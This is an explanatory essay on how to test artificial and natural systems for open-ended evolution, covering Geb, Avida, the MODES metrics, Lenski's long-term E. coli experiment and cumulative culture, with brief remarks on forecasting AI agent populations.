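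Researchers have a similar dispute about four-limbed land animals. Some had argued that the number of species grew without limit, perhaps tenfold in the last 100 million years. *The apparent exponential radiation of Phanerozoic land vertebrates is an artefact* (2020) attributes the exponential pattern to differences in where people have found fossils.

Geography may also explain some of the real growth in diversity. Ecologists find that larger areas hold more species, but doubling the area less than doubles the number of species. Standish assumed that the number of species grows as the area raised to the power 0.3. If one supercontinent breaks into six equal pieces and almost nothing migrates between them, the total number of species rises by a factor of 6 × (1/6)^0.3, or about 3.5. He called this a rough calculation, but it would account for a significant part of the growth in diversity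 since the Permian period, which ended about 250 million years ago. This kind of growth would stop once the continents stopped separating.

Researchers still disagree about whether there is a ceiling on diversity. *Post-extinction recovery of the Phanerozoic oceans and biodiversity hotspots* (2022) describes one camp that thinks the Earth can hold only so many species, and another that thinks life is so far from any such limit that we can ignore it. The paper proposes looking at regions separately. If there are ceilings, each region's diversity should level off when it reaches its limit. If there are none, regions that have had longer to accumulate species should have more of them.

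*Unravelling the drivers of marine biodiversity across the Phanerozoic* (2025) gives ceilings on diversity a larger role than the 2022 paper did. In its simulations, climate and geography set how many species the seas can hold, and diversity stays close to that number. The simulations reproduce a strong rise in diversity between the Jurassic and the Cretaceous without any biological innovation. But simulated diversity levels off at the end of the Cretaceous, 66 million years ago, while fossil diversity keeps rising. The mismatch could arise because the model leaves something out or because older fossils are less well preserved and sampled.

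If diversity did level off, the biosphere would move to class 2, the highest class Echo reached. New families would still have replaced old ones for half a billion years, so the fossils remain good evidence that novelty continues. They are much weaker evidence that the number of coexisting kinds grows without limit, and that number is the only statistic that separates the biosphere from Echo in this test.

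### Toy models that reached class 3

Maley, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, tried to build the simplest system that would pass the test. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, he first relaxed the test to require only that diversity keep growing until the system nears its limits, since any system must eventually run out of room. He thought life on Earth was still in this growth phase because most of the sunlight that reaches the planet goes unused. In his view, Tierra hit its limit before the effects of its starting conditions had worn off.

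Maley's four Urmodels share a grid of 256 by 256 squares. Each square can hold one species, represented by a string of 32 bits, and the first species usually starts in the middle. In Urmodel 1, species spread into empty neighbouring squares and mutate every time. Diversity rises until Maley stops the run, with half the grid full. But there is no selection, and the model behaves exactly like its shadow. Diversity can therefore grow even when nothing is adapting, which is a reason for caution in interpreting the fossil record too.

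Urmodel 2 adds competition, which the species most unlike its neighbours wins. Diversity and mean activity both grew, but new activity drifted towards zero.

In Urmodel 3 the species are parasites, and every square contains a host with its own fixed string of bits. A parasite can displace its neighbour if it matches the neighbour's host at least as well as the neighbour does. Diversity and mean activity kept growing and new activity was positive, so Maley called it the first artificial system known to show unbounded evolutionary activity. In Urmodel 4 the hosts evolve too, and a host does better the less its parasites match it. Diversity grew again, new activity stayed above the shadow's, and mean activity levelled off as it does in the fossil record.

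Maley conceded that nobody would be satisfied with Urmodel 3 as an open-ended system. It supplies ready-made places to live, whereas living things create many of each other's opportunities, and it never produces anything surprising. He had deliberately left complexity out, and concluded that a better test would also require the complexity of the most complex organisms to increase without limit.

Channon rejected both claims. In Urmodel 3, new activity was lower than in the shadow throughout the run. Maley expected the two to cross because new activity was rising while the shadow's was falling, but Channon saw no reason to think they would. In Urmodel 4, mean activity was lower than in the shadow, so nothing remained after subtracting the shadow's activity. These objections are sound, because a system that does worse than its shadow hasn't passed the test as Bedau and colleagues defined it.

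Channon also objected that Maley had examined only the initial growth stage. The same objection applies to the biosphere if life is still in its growth phase. Channon later made much the same point, writing that a claim of unbounded diversity in the biosphere really means that diversity has not reached its limit yet. Anyone who accepts the fossil record as evidence of unbounded growth can't dismiss an artificial system just because it is still growing.

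Urmodel 4's low mean activity also exposed a flaw in the statistics. In this model, a mutation that helps a parasite spreads until the hosts evolve a defence that makes it useless. Selection can therefore make useful components die out sooner than they would by chance, and the test counts their short lives as a lack of adaptation. Maley suggested counting the components that have become unusually common while still young. The original statistics could also miss adaptation in software, where a good program may last only until someone writes a better one.

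### Is open-endedness too easy?

Arend Hintze went further than Maley in showing how easy such successes are to produce. His agents start in the middle of a grid and follow a path that their genes encode as left, right and forward moves. Agents earn points for every square on their path, but the more agents have crossed a square, the fewer points each gets for it, so there is always a reward for going where others haven't. Hintze measured an agent's complexity by the size of its genome after compression with a standard program. Both this complexity and the differences between agents that evolved in separate runs grew exponentially.

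Hintze claimed that this system met every requirement researchers had proposed for open-ended evolution, though its behaviour was underwhelming. He concluded that the field should define complexity and diversity better and stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake. He argued that the complexity of what an evolving system produces makes it exciting.

Taylor agreed that the field needed better definitions but disputed that the system met all the requirements, including his own. He also thought Hintze had confused the goal of reaching a given level of complexity with the goal of continuing to innovate after that.

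In Taylor's analysis, Hintze's system is open-ended only in a limited way. Agents keep exploring because other agents change which paths score well. But the scoring rule never changes, and each gene always means the same movement, so the agents can find new paths forever without finding a new kind of behavior. Taylor suggested that genes should instead build structures whose effects depend on the physics of their environment, as in simulations where evolved bodies have to push against the ground to move.

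Hintze was right that a measure of complexity can be easy to increase. His agents only ever learned to walk somewhere else, and his measure scores an agent that wanders without any pattern as highly complex because irregular sequences compress badly. AI agents that earned points for writing what no other agent had written could produce the same growth in measured complexity. This is a reason to distrust the measure, but it doesn't make lasting innovation any easier to achieve.

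## Geb: the artificial system that passed the test

Hintze's agents competed under a scoring rule that he had written. Alastair Channon built Geb without one. Its agents mate with and kill one another, and nothing else decides which of them leave descendants. In 2001 Channon reported that Geb was the first artificial system to pass the activity test. He then attacked the test and replaced it with a stricter one. By 2024 Geb was still the only self-contained artificial system to have passed that too. (A self-contained system receives no continuing input of novelty from people, nature or another system, which excludes the internet and the global economy.)

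### How Geb works

Geb's world is a grid of 20 by 20 squares whose opposite edges join up. Each square holds at most one agent, so the population can't exceed 400. Each agent is controlled by a neural network, a set of connected units (neurons) that pass signals to one another. The network can make the agent mate with or kill the agent in front, turn left or right, or move forward. A newborn goes into the square beyond the mate or, if that square is occupied, takes the mate's place.

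Every neuron has a label made of 0s and 1s. An output neuron triggers mating if its label starts with 01 and killing if it starts with 100. Input neurons pick up the outputs of nearby agents. For example, in an input neuron labelled 10011, the first 1 means right, so the neuron responds to agents on the right whose output labels start with 0011. Outputs whose labels start with 00 trigger no action, but other agents can still detect them, so they can become signals.

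An agent's neural network grows from its genome, a string of bits that encodes growth rules. The network starts with three neurons. At each time step, Geb finds the rule that best matches each neuron's label, replaces the neuron with zero, one or two others, and connects them as the rule specifies. A specific rule overrides a general one, so a lineage can refine a rule that already works and keep the old version as a fallback. The first genomes are each a single 0. A child's genome joins a piece from each parent's genome, with the cut in the second parent's shifted by one bit. One random bit then flips. The shift lets genomes grow longer over generations.

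For the first ten or twenty thousand time steps, most agents do something very simple, such as always moving forward and killing. In every run that Channon described in 2006, the first species to dominate then spun in tight circles while trying to both mate and kill. Its members kept one another spinning with their signals. An attacker had to time its approach exactly. Because the spinners mated just before killing, their offspring usually appeared safely on the far side of the victim.

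The killing left empty squares, where Channon found agents he called rebels. A rebel's input neurons matched the signals that spinners used to keep one another going, and the rebel used those signals to turn towards a spinner, hold its direction and attack. After that, Channon could no longer work out what the agents were doing. The numbers of agents mating and killing kept shifting, which suggested that new species were still appearing, but he needed statistics to test this.

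### Passing the test, then attacking it

Channon used as components the growth rules that agents used, which he later loosely called active genes. Whole genomes would have been a poor choice because many mutations change a genome without changing the agent. The run he reported lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million births. Every thousand steps, he recorded which genes were in use in both Geb and its neutral shadow.

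Total and mean activity rose quickly in Geb and much more slowly in the shadow, and new activity stayed positive. Diversity stayed within limits because an agent could have only 20 neurons and the world could hold only a couple of species at a time. Geb therefore passed differently from the fossil record, in which the number of families grew. Geb kept a limited number of genes, which lasted longer and longer. Bedau and colleagues did not list this way of passing in their main table, but they allowed it in a footnote.

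Seventeen of the 20 runs gave this result. In two others, the population almost died out, and the survivors lost their adaptations because reproduction then depended on chance. In the remaining run, the only surviving species stopped reproducing and turned on the spot, trying to kill. A few agents from any other run quickly displaced it, so Channon attributed this outcome to the small population.

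His first objection to the test was that the shadow eventually stops showing how long the real population's genes would have lasted by luck. The shadow starts out identical to the real population, but after millions of steps of random selection the two contain very different genes. A mutation in a well-adapted gene is probably more likely to produce another working gene than a mutation in a random one.

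The other objection was to the use of the mean. In a world that always contains 50 genes, a single gene that never dies out raises the mean by one every 50 snapshots, without limit, even if the other 49 constantly come and go. Channon proposed the median instead, since it describes a typical gene. But when he calculated the median for Geb, it rose in the shadow as well, and the difference between the two medians appeared to level off. In 2001 he judged the result inconclusive.

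### Normalising each component

Channon's repair was to reset the shadow after every snapshot to an exact copy of the real population. The shadow then runs under random selection for a thousand steps, until the next snapshot. Each gene gains a point if it is present in the real population but not in the shadow, and loses a point if only the shadow has it. If both have it, its score doesn't change. The score for component i, called its normalised activity, is

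aᵢ(t) = Σ (real presence − shadow presence),

where the sum runs over all snapshots up to t, and presence is 1 or 0. A component that is missing from the real population at t counts as zero for that snapshot.

The three surviving components from the earlier example lasted 4, 3 and 1 steps. Suppose the shadow contained them at 2, 3 and 0 of the snapshots.

| Component | Real presence | Shadow presence | Normalised activity |
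|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Median | 3 | 2 | 1 |

B scores zero because the shadow had it every time. B may be useless, or a thousand steps of random selection may have been too few to remove it. Useful genes in Geb often had several spare copies in the same genome, which helped them survive without selection. Even so, the longest-lasting genes often vanished from the shadow between resets, so Channon judged the interval long enough.

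C's single point could easily be luck. A gene that makes no difference to an agent is as likely to lose points as to gain them, so the lowest score in a run roughly shows how far luck can move a score in either direction. No gene in 20 new runs fell as low as −30. Channon therefore treated a gene as adaptive once it reached 30, and counted it towards new activity only at that moment.

Under the 1998 test, a system passed if its total activity grew without limit while new activity continued. Channon also required its median activity to grow without limit. Geb passed this stricter test in 15 of the 20 new runs. Of the other five, three came close to extinction and two stagnated.

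Taken literally, the new condition is one the fossil record would fail. The mean activity of the fossil families stayed bounded, and the median of a set of positive numbers is at most twice their mean, so the median stayed bounded too. A system whose components appear and disappear can therefore fail Channon's version even if the number of components keeps growing.

### Attempts to fool the test

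Stout and Spector (2005), in *Validation of evolutionary activity metrics for long-term evolutionary dynamics*, challenged the scheme by trying to get obviously unlifelike systems to pass. According to Channon's later summary, they tried populations that changed only by chance, populations with a fixed goal, and populations whose goal changed at regular intervals, starting with simple goals and moving to more complicated ones. None passed.

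Stout and Spector found that simple goals forced a trade-off between innovation and persistence. To have both, a system needs goals that keep changing in ways that keep old solutions useful, which they called "a tall order". They also considered normalising each component particularly important because it prevents false passes when the real population and its shadow diverge.

The experiments make an accidental pass less likely, but a rather dull system could still satisfy the definition. Suppose that 26 of a world's 50 genes never die out, and that useful newcomers keep replacing one another in the other 24 places. The median rises forever, and new activity continues provided the newcomers last long enough to count, yet the world never contains more than 50 genes. Raising the median requires a majority of genes to last, whereas one was enough to raise the mean, but the number of useful genes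 still doesn't have to grow.

Passing the test in a world of fixed size also cannot show that useful novelty is arriving faster. Each gene gains at most one point per snapshot, so 50 genes together gain at most 50 points per snapshot, however inventive the population becomes.

### Five steps, and a system that failed at the third

In 2024 Channon combined the revised test with two further steps, which deal with growth in complexity.

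| Step | What the researcher does | Artificial systems that had succeeded by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks whether total activity keeps growing, without using a shadow | Geb and a computational ecosystem by Pichler |
| 2 | Runs a regularly reset shadow and normalises each component's activity | (A calculation, with no pass or fail) |
| 3 | Checks whether normalised total and median activity keep growing while new activity continues | Geb |
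| 4 | Raises the limits on resources and checks whether complexity reaches a higher ceiling | Geb, the only one tested |
| 5 | Measures how quickly that ceiling rises as resources increase | None at a rate Channon thought sufficient |

The first step takes little effort and can save a researcher from building a shadow for a system that has already levelled off. But passing it means little, as a recent test of another system shows. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) applied the first three steps to the Tree of Life Simulation, which Sinapayen had created. Its agents move around a grid, eat one another and clone themselves. They inherit numerical traits, such as speed, lifespan and the energy they spend on each offspring. De Pinho and Sinapayen treated each value of a trait as a gene, so a speed of 3 was one component and a speed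 of 4 another.

The simulation was run 20 times, for two million timesteps each. Total activity seemed to keep growing in eight runs and to level off in four, and the other eight were unclear. No run passed the third step of the test. New activity was almost always zero, and normalised total and median activity fell below zero in every run, including the eight with apparent growth, which had passed the first step. The growth in those eight runs was therefore not evidence that selection was preserving useful genes.

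De Pinho and Sinapayen classified the curves by eye and wrote that a more systematic method would be better. Channon also read Geb's trends from plotted curves, so the Geb study has the same weakness. De Pinho and Sinapayen acknowledged that their simulation might pass if they counted individuals or species as components. Their choice of component made innovation hard to detect, because a new value of speed is only variation in Banzhaf's terms, and their list of genes left out the sensors that determine which prey an agent can detect.

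### How slowly Geb's ceiling rises

The fourth step tests for indefinite scalability, an idea from David Ackley. A system has this property if adding resources, such as space, population or memory, can raise any ceiling it reaches. Channon recommends that researchers report how far they have raised the limits without finding an end.

In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019), Channon measured an agent's complexity by the number of different genes that took part in growing its neural network, and recorded the most complex agent in the population. He used worlds 10, 20, 40 and 80 squares long, with limits of 20, 40, 80 and 160 neurons per agent, and ran every combination 20 times.

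When Channon raised only the limit on neurons or only the limit on space, complexity approached a ceiling. It kept growing across the whole range he tested when he raised both together.

The maximum might be higher in a bigger world for two uninteresting reasons. Agents with more neurons might accumulate useless genes, or a larger population might contain more extreme individuals, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest in a village. Channon rejected each explanation because raising the corresponding limit alone had only a bounded effect. But the two could act together. If the number of useless genes varies randomly between agents, the highest number among N agents can grow with the logarithm of N, as long as the agents have enough neurons to use them. Raising either limit alone would then also have a bounded effect. Repeating the experiment with random selection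 at each size would show how much of the growth depends on usefulness.

Whatever its cause, the growth was slow. For worlds in which the neuron limit is twice the world's length, the fitted line is

complexity = 10.167525 + 1.866825 × log₂(s).

Here s is a unitless scale factor. The world is 10s squares long, so the population can reach 100s², and each agent can have up to 20s neurons. Each doubling of s quadruples the maximum population and doubles the neuron limit, but adds fewer than two genes.

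| Scale, s | World length | Maximum population | Maximum neurons per agent | Genes in the most complex agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 20 | 10.2 |
| 8 | 80 | 6,400 | 160 | 15.8 |
| 8 million | 80 million | 6.4 quadrillion | 160 million | 53.0 |

The last row is a thought experiment from Channon's 2024 paper. It multiplies the length and neuron limit of his largest worlds by a million, which raises s from 8 to 8 million. The formula takes the logarithm of s, and using the population of 6.4 quadrillion instead would wrongly give about 108 genes. With the correct value, a trillion times as many agents gives a little over three times the complexity. Humans, mice and the worm *C. elegans* each have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Geb would need about 10,700 doublings of s to match them, but its agents would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe after about 130 doublings.

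This extrapolation could be badly wrong, because the experiment covered only three doublings of s and the thought experiment adds 20 more. A power law that matches the fitted line at s = 1 and s = 8 differs from it by less than 0.3 genes at the two sizes in between. But at s = 8 million, the power law predicts about 290 genes, which is more than five times Channon's figure but still very few for a population of 6.4 quadrillion.

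*Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites the 2019 experiment as evidence that computing resources partly limit what artificial life can generate. Geb supports this, since its ceiling rose when Channon added resources. But it rose so slowly that more computing power alone would achieve little, much as Ray expected of a larger soup in Tierra. Channon thinks the most promising way to faster growth is a system that can also produce major transitions or improve its own ability to evolve. He points out that slow growth may be consistent with life on Earth, where there are about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and other cells without a nucleus.

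Of the worlds in the table that Channon ran, the largest could hold 64 times as many agents as the smallest, and its most complex agent had between five and six more genes. A forecaster who knew only that Geb had passed the test for unbounded evolution would probably have expected a much larger gain.

### Behaviour that nobody can interpret

Channon argued that even logarithmic growth would be enough to evolve more complex behaviour than anyone has yet observed in artificial life. Geb may already have evolved such behaviour, but nobody can tell. The behaviours he could identify, such as following, fleeing and mimicking, come from early in its evolution. Later networks were too tangled to analyse, and watching the agents move around the grid didn't reveal what was new about them.

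This matters because observing what has evolved is a way to find out whether the statistics are wrong. The high activity scores would be more convincing if an agent's new genes produced an obviously new way of hunting, but researchers would suspect the measure if the agents were still spinning in circles after six million steps. For most of Geb's history, the activity statistics are the only evidence that anything useful was still appearing. Channon suggested giving future agents bodies with moving parts, as in Karl Sims's simulated creatures, whose evolved ways of moving are easy to recognise and describe.

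## Avida and Lenski's bacteria: gains that slow without stopping

Avida's organisms are much easier to interpret than Geb's because researchers choose Avida's tasks in advance. Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida, a relative of Tierra, in 1993. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, it became the most widely used digital system for studying evolution. Richard Lenski, a biologist at Michigan State University, has used Avida and also started an experiment with twelve flasks of bacteria in 1988 that is still running. Avida and the bacteria are both relevant to testing the claim that progress has a limit.

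### Rewards for logic

As in Tierra, the organisms are self-copying programs that mutate, but each occupies one cell of a grid, and every newborn replaces an existing organism. Running an instruction uses one unit of energy. An organism receives energy in proportion to its length, and it can multiply that amount by performing logic functions on 32-bit strings.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, rewarded nine such functions. Only one of the 26 available instructions, nand, performs logic. It gives 0 if both input bits are 1, and otherwise gives 1. Organisms have to build every other logic function from it. The hardest of the nine, EQU, gives 1 wherever two input strings agree, and needs at least five nands. Performing a function that needs n nands multiplies an organism's energy by 2^n, so NOT, which needs one, doubles it, and EQU multiplies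 it by 32. An organism can earn each reward only once in its life.

Every population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor that could reproduce but couldn't perform any logic functions. After about 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved the logic function EQU. Lenski and colleagues then ran another 50 populations that were rewarded only for EQU. None of them evolved it, even though they tried more genotypes, about 21.5 million per population on average compared with 12.2 million in the first 50.

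No particular simpler function was essential, though. The researchers tried all 36 ways of withholding one or two of the eight simpler rewards, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once under each, and in 124 of the 360 populations (34%), compared with 46% when every function earned a reward. The difference could be due to chance.

Lenski and colleagues could see why the simpler rewards mattered, because Avida keeps a complete record of ancestry. In one population, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and deleting any of 35 of them destroyed the function. Twenty-two of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. The last mutation changed only one instruction, and most of the others were already in place because they had been useful for something else. The mutation just before it had disabled a simpler function and cut the organism's fitness by more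 than half, but when the researchers reversed that mutation in the organism that performed EQU, it lost the ability.

### A list that runs out

These populations accumulated useful novelty, but only up to a calculable limit. The nine rewards multiply to 2^25, so an organism that performs every function gets about 33.6 million times its basic energy. After that, it can become fitter only by copying itself more efficiently. The ancestor ran 189 instructions to copy its own 50. An organism has to run at least one copy instruction for each instruction it copies, so copying efficiency can improve less than fourfold. No organism in this experiment could therefore be more than about 127 million times as fit as the ancestor.

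That is an enormous range, but the population that Lenski and colleagues traced had used up most of it. Its winning lineage went through 344 genetic changes and performed all nine functions from the 306th onwards. If a member had then evolved a three-input function, it would have received no reward, so selection would not have favored the new ability. A count of rewarded functions therefore cannot go above nine.

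*The MODES Toolbox* cites earlier work in which fitness in Avida increased indefinitely. With a fixed list of rewards, the runs must have ended before the organisms got close to maximum fitness.

### Measuring four properties separately

Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues designed MODES (Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems) to compare very different systems without a neutral shadow for each. They thought classifying systems as open-ended or not had been mostly unproductive, and preferred to score each system on four separate properties.

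Before measuring anything, the researcher applies a persistence filter. They label every organism alive at some moment, wait t generations, and keep only those that still have living descendants. When the components are genomes, the researcher also replaces each instruction in turn with a blank one and keeps only the sites where this lowers fitness. Two genomes that differ only in useless code then count as the same component.

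Suppose components A and B passed the filter at the previous time point, C passed at an earlier one, and B, C and D pass now.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Components that pass now but did not pass last time | 2 (C and D) |
| Novelty | Components that pass now and never passed before | 1 (D) |
| Complexity | Largest number of useful sites in any component that passes | 30, if B, C and D have 30, 24 and 12 |
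| Ecology | −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each component's share of those that pass | 1.5, if the shares are a half, a quarter and a quarter |

The first test, on NK landscapes, showed that the distinction between change and novelty was useful. In these landscapes, a genome is a string of N bits, and each bit's effect on fitness depends on K of its neighbours. With N set to 20, complexity rose to its maximum of 20 and stopped. In the standard version, all but one of the runs had stopped producing novelty by the end. In another version, genomes lost fitness if they were too similar to others. Change stayed high in that version but novelty did not, because the populations were returning to genomes they had already had.

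The second test used Avida, with and without rewards for the nine logic functions. Without rewards, complexity rose quickly, fell and then levelled off as the organisms became shorter and more efficient copiers. With rewards, complexity was still rising at the end of the runs. But novelty in Avida was gradually declining, probably because useful mutations were getting harder to find. Forecasts based only on complexity would therefore have been the opposite of those based only on novelty.

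Channon raised the strong objection that the filter, unlike a shadow, doesn't exclude components that persist without being useful. If a population survives for t generations, at least one of its lineages must have survived too, even if every parent was picked at random. A longer wait reduces the number of lineages that survive by chance, but never to zero. In a well-mixed population of N organisms without selection, it typically takes about 2N generations for all lineages but one to die out. Dolson and colleagues mostly waited N generations and relied on selection to eliminate lineages faster.

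They acknowledged that some lineages get through by luck, and saw this mainly as an advantage, since chance is part of evolution. But of the NK landscape versions they tested, only the one with a high mutation rate reliably kept producing novelty to the end, and they explained this by chance keeping new lineages alive for longer than t. Those populations were also less complex than the standard ones. The MODES novelty score is therefore reasonable evidence that novelty continues, but poor evidence that useful novelty is accumulating.

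### Twelve flasks

*The MODES Toolbox* also criticises judging whether growth has a limit by looking for a flattening line on a graph. It recommends fitting several mathematical models and seeing which fits best, and gives Lenski's bacteria as the example.

Lenski started the experiment on 24 February 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli*, all from essentially the same strain. Fox and Lenski (2015) describe the routine in *From Here to Eternity*. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where glucose is the food that runs out first. The transferred bacteria go through between six and seven generations, multiplying a hundredfold, before the next transfer. Every 75 days, or 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample of each population. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so researchers can thaw an ancestor and make it compete with its descendants.

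The experiment moved to Texas in 2022, under Jeffrey Barrick, and has since returned to Michigan. According to *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025), it restarted there at 82,000 generations on 10 September 2025, and the laboratory froze the samples for generation 82,500 that November. At the usual pace, it would reach about 85,000 generations by December 2026.

To measure fitness, researchers mix an evolved population with a reference strain, let the two compete for the same glucose, and divide the evolved population's growth rate by the reference strain's. A fitness of 1.5 means the evolved bacteria grow one and a half times as fast. Conditions in the flasks are the same every day, and biologists often presume that organisms in an unchanging environment must eventually run out of ways to improve.

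### A curve with a ceiling and one without

Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Richard Lenski tested this presumption in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations* (2013). They had measurements of fitness relative to the ancestor over 50,000 generations, and the gains were clearly slowing down. They compared two curves that both slow down. One is a hyperbola, which approaches a ceiling:

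w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431).

The other is a power law, which has none:

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950.

In both, w is average fitness and t is the number of generations. As t grows, the fraction t / (t + 4431) approaches 1, so the hyperbola can never pass 1.7007.

| Generation | Curve with a ceiling | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
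| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The hyperbola and the power law both fitted the data well, and the power law fitted better. But the two curves differ by only about 3% at generation 50,000, and someone who tries enough formulas will usually find one that fits. Wiser and colleagues ran a more convincing test by fitting both curves to only the early measurements, such as those from the first 20,000 generations, and using them to predict the rest. The hyperbola consistently predicted too little improvement, while the power law was accurate. In Nautilus' *Can Life Ever Be Perfectly Adapted to Its Environment*, Wiser says the bacteria had already surpassed a limit the team had calculated.

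Two years later, predictions could be tested on new generations. In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations, using samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. They needed that many because the expected gains were only a few per cent.

| Generations | Gain predicted with a ceiling | Gain predicted by the power law | Measured gain |
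|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Whole period | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

Only the second row is a full forecast, because the curves were fitted to data up to generation 50,000. The hyperbola made its worst prediction there, about a fifth of the real gain. The power law's prediction was also too low, but chance could explain the difference. Over the whole period, its error was just large enough to be statistically significant. All nine populations became fitter in both intervals. If the power law is wrong, these data suggest that the true curve slows down even less.

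The result rules out a ceiling of 1.70 approached in this particular way, but not a ceiling of 3, which the power law wouldn't reach for tens of millions of generations. Lenski and colleagues point out that even after millions of generations the power law predicts growth no faster than some bacteria already achieve in ideal conditions, so its predictions remain physically possible over that time. The power law's success doesn't explain why the gains are slowing. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) analysed the same experiment and found that several mechanisms could produce a slowing curve like this one, including some in which mutations don't directly affect one another's benefits.

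Still, successful prediction is much better evidence than a good fit, because people usually choose a curve after seeing the data it must fit. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues drew through METR's time horizons fitted better than the exponential but predicted worse. A forecaster with a long data record can run this kind of test now by fitting the curves to the first half and seeing which one better predicts the second.

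The power law also shows that a process with no ceiling can still improve very slowly. Once t is large, fitness rises by about 24% each time the number of generations grows tenfold. Going from 60,000 generations to 600,000 would take more than 200 years of daily transfers. Bedau and colleagues' definition requires growth in proportion to time, so this fitness curve would count as bounded under it. Evidence that an agent population improves like these bacteria would give good grounds to expect further improvement, but less of it each year.

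### What the fitness curve leaves out

Fitness can rise without anything new in kind. Most of the early changes in the flasks were adjustments, such as larger cells and a quicker start after each transfer. But in 2003, after about 31,000 generations, one flask became cloudier. As Mauger (2025) recounts in *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU*, some of its bacteria had evolved to eat citrate. The liquid had always contained citrate to help the cells take up iron, but *E. coli* normally can't use it as food. The citrate-eating bacteria digested it poorly at first, but it gave them a large food supply that their competitors couldn't use.

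No other flask has produced anything comparable. *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (The Panda's Thumb, 2008) explains that the new ability depended on earlier accidents in that population's genes. Two populations can look much alike and be about equally fit when only one carries the mutations, probably useless at the time, that make the next step possible. Measuring fitness wouldn't reveal which one. EQU sometimes depended on earlier mutations too, but in Avida the researchers could identify the necessary mutation and reverse it.

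The citrate eaters are also missing from the fitness curve. The standard competition doesn't give meaningful results for them, so Wiser and colleagues dropped that population once it had evolved the ability to eat citrate, and the 2015 study left it out entirely. The power law therefore describes how the bacteria got better at a way of life they already had. It doesn't measure how often new ways of life appear, and one case in twelve flasks is too few to estimate a rate.

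In *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017) sequenced DNA from all twelve populations at intervals of 500 generations. They found signs of rapid adaptation throughout, with several beneficial mutations competing at the same time, even though fitness was rising ever more slowly. Lenski had expected each successful mutation to drive its competitors extinct, but in most populations separate lineages coexisted for long periods and continued to evolve. Useful mutations can therefore keep appearing while their total benefit grows more and more slowly, so forecasters have to specify which of the two they are predicting.

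An abstract on the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's website describes another kind of novelty, proto-genes, which are stretches of DNA that may later become new genes. They emerged often and could persist, but most of the mutations behind them occurred early in the experiment, often within the first 20,000 generations.

One of the latest findings shows that a mutation can persist without being useful. Half of the original populations carried a single mutation that turns their colonies from red to white on a test plate and makes no difference to fitness in the flasks. Alexa Morton, who managed the daily transfers in Texas, described on Barrick's site how one of these populations turned red again. At generation 80,000, one colony was red among about a hundred white ones. By 80,500 about half were red, and at 80,767 all 54 were. Sequencing showed that the original mutation had reversed exactly,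 which nobody had seen before in more than 30 years of the experiment. Since the reversal is useless in the flasks, it must have spread along with a beneficial mutation elsewhere in the same genome. It would still pass a persistence filter applied to single genes. Measured against Channon's regularly reset shadow, it would score a few points while it spread, and none once the whole population carried it, because the shadow would then carry it too.

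## Human technology and culture: novelty that has lasted

Humans are the closest known example of a population of language-using agents that keeps producing new things. Our ancestors were making stone tools more than two million years ago, and inventors are still filing patents. Channon and colleagues regard human culture as a real-world case of open-ended evolution. Inventors keep finding new phenomena in nature to exploit, so human culture isn't a self-contained system. A car, for example, uses the energy that diesel releases when it burns. Agents that only exchange text may lack such a supply of new phenomena.

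### Cultures that accumulate and cultures that only vary

Other animals also have culture, in the sense that they learn behaviour from one another. In *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022) call a culture cumulative if its members modify what they have learned and pass on the modified version. In a non-cumulative culture, behaviour may change constantly, but the changes don't last, so later ones can't build on them.

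Borg and colleagues also distinguish wide growth, which adds separate traditions, from tall growth, which builds on one tradition. Suppose one group catches fish by hitting them with rocks and another uses sticks. Having both methods is wide growth. Growth is tall if the first group starts throwing its rocks, then ties fibres to them to pull them back, and eventually joins the fibres into a net. It is also tall if the second group sharpens its sticks, lengthens them into spears and adds stone tips. By then, neither group could easily switch to the other's method.

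Chimpanzee culture is mostly wide. Chimpanzees fish for termites with grass, reach for distant objects with sticks and scoop algae out of water with branches, and none of these techniques depends on another. According to a theory that Borg and colleagues draw on, apes don't copy such techniques. One ape draws another's attention to the right place or object, and the second works out the technique for itself. This would mean that ape culture can't progress beyond what a single ape could invent. Some evidence contradicts the theory, but it comes mostly from narrow tasks in highly structured settings.

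Agents that run on the same model could give a similar false impression of accumulation. If a new agent writes the same program as the others without access to their artifacts, the program is not evidence that the population has built on earlier work.

Borg and colleagues conclude that human culture is probably the only one that is both cumulative and unbounded, and they think the ability to copy know-how is a key reason. But they don't require changes to be improvements for a culture to count as cumulative, since a tradition can also accumulate useless or harmful changes. Showing that a culture is cumulative therefore doesn't show that it is accumulating useful novelty.

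### Heaps' law

Heaps' law describes how the number of distinct items in a sequence, such as the different words in a book, grows as the sequence gets longer. The number of distinct items among the first N is proportional to N^β, where β is usually between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, a text has to be four times as long to contain twice as many different words.

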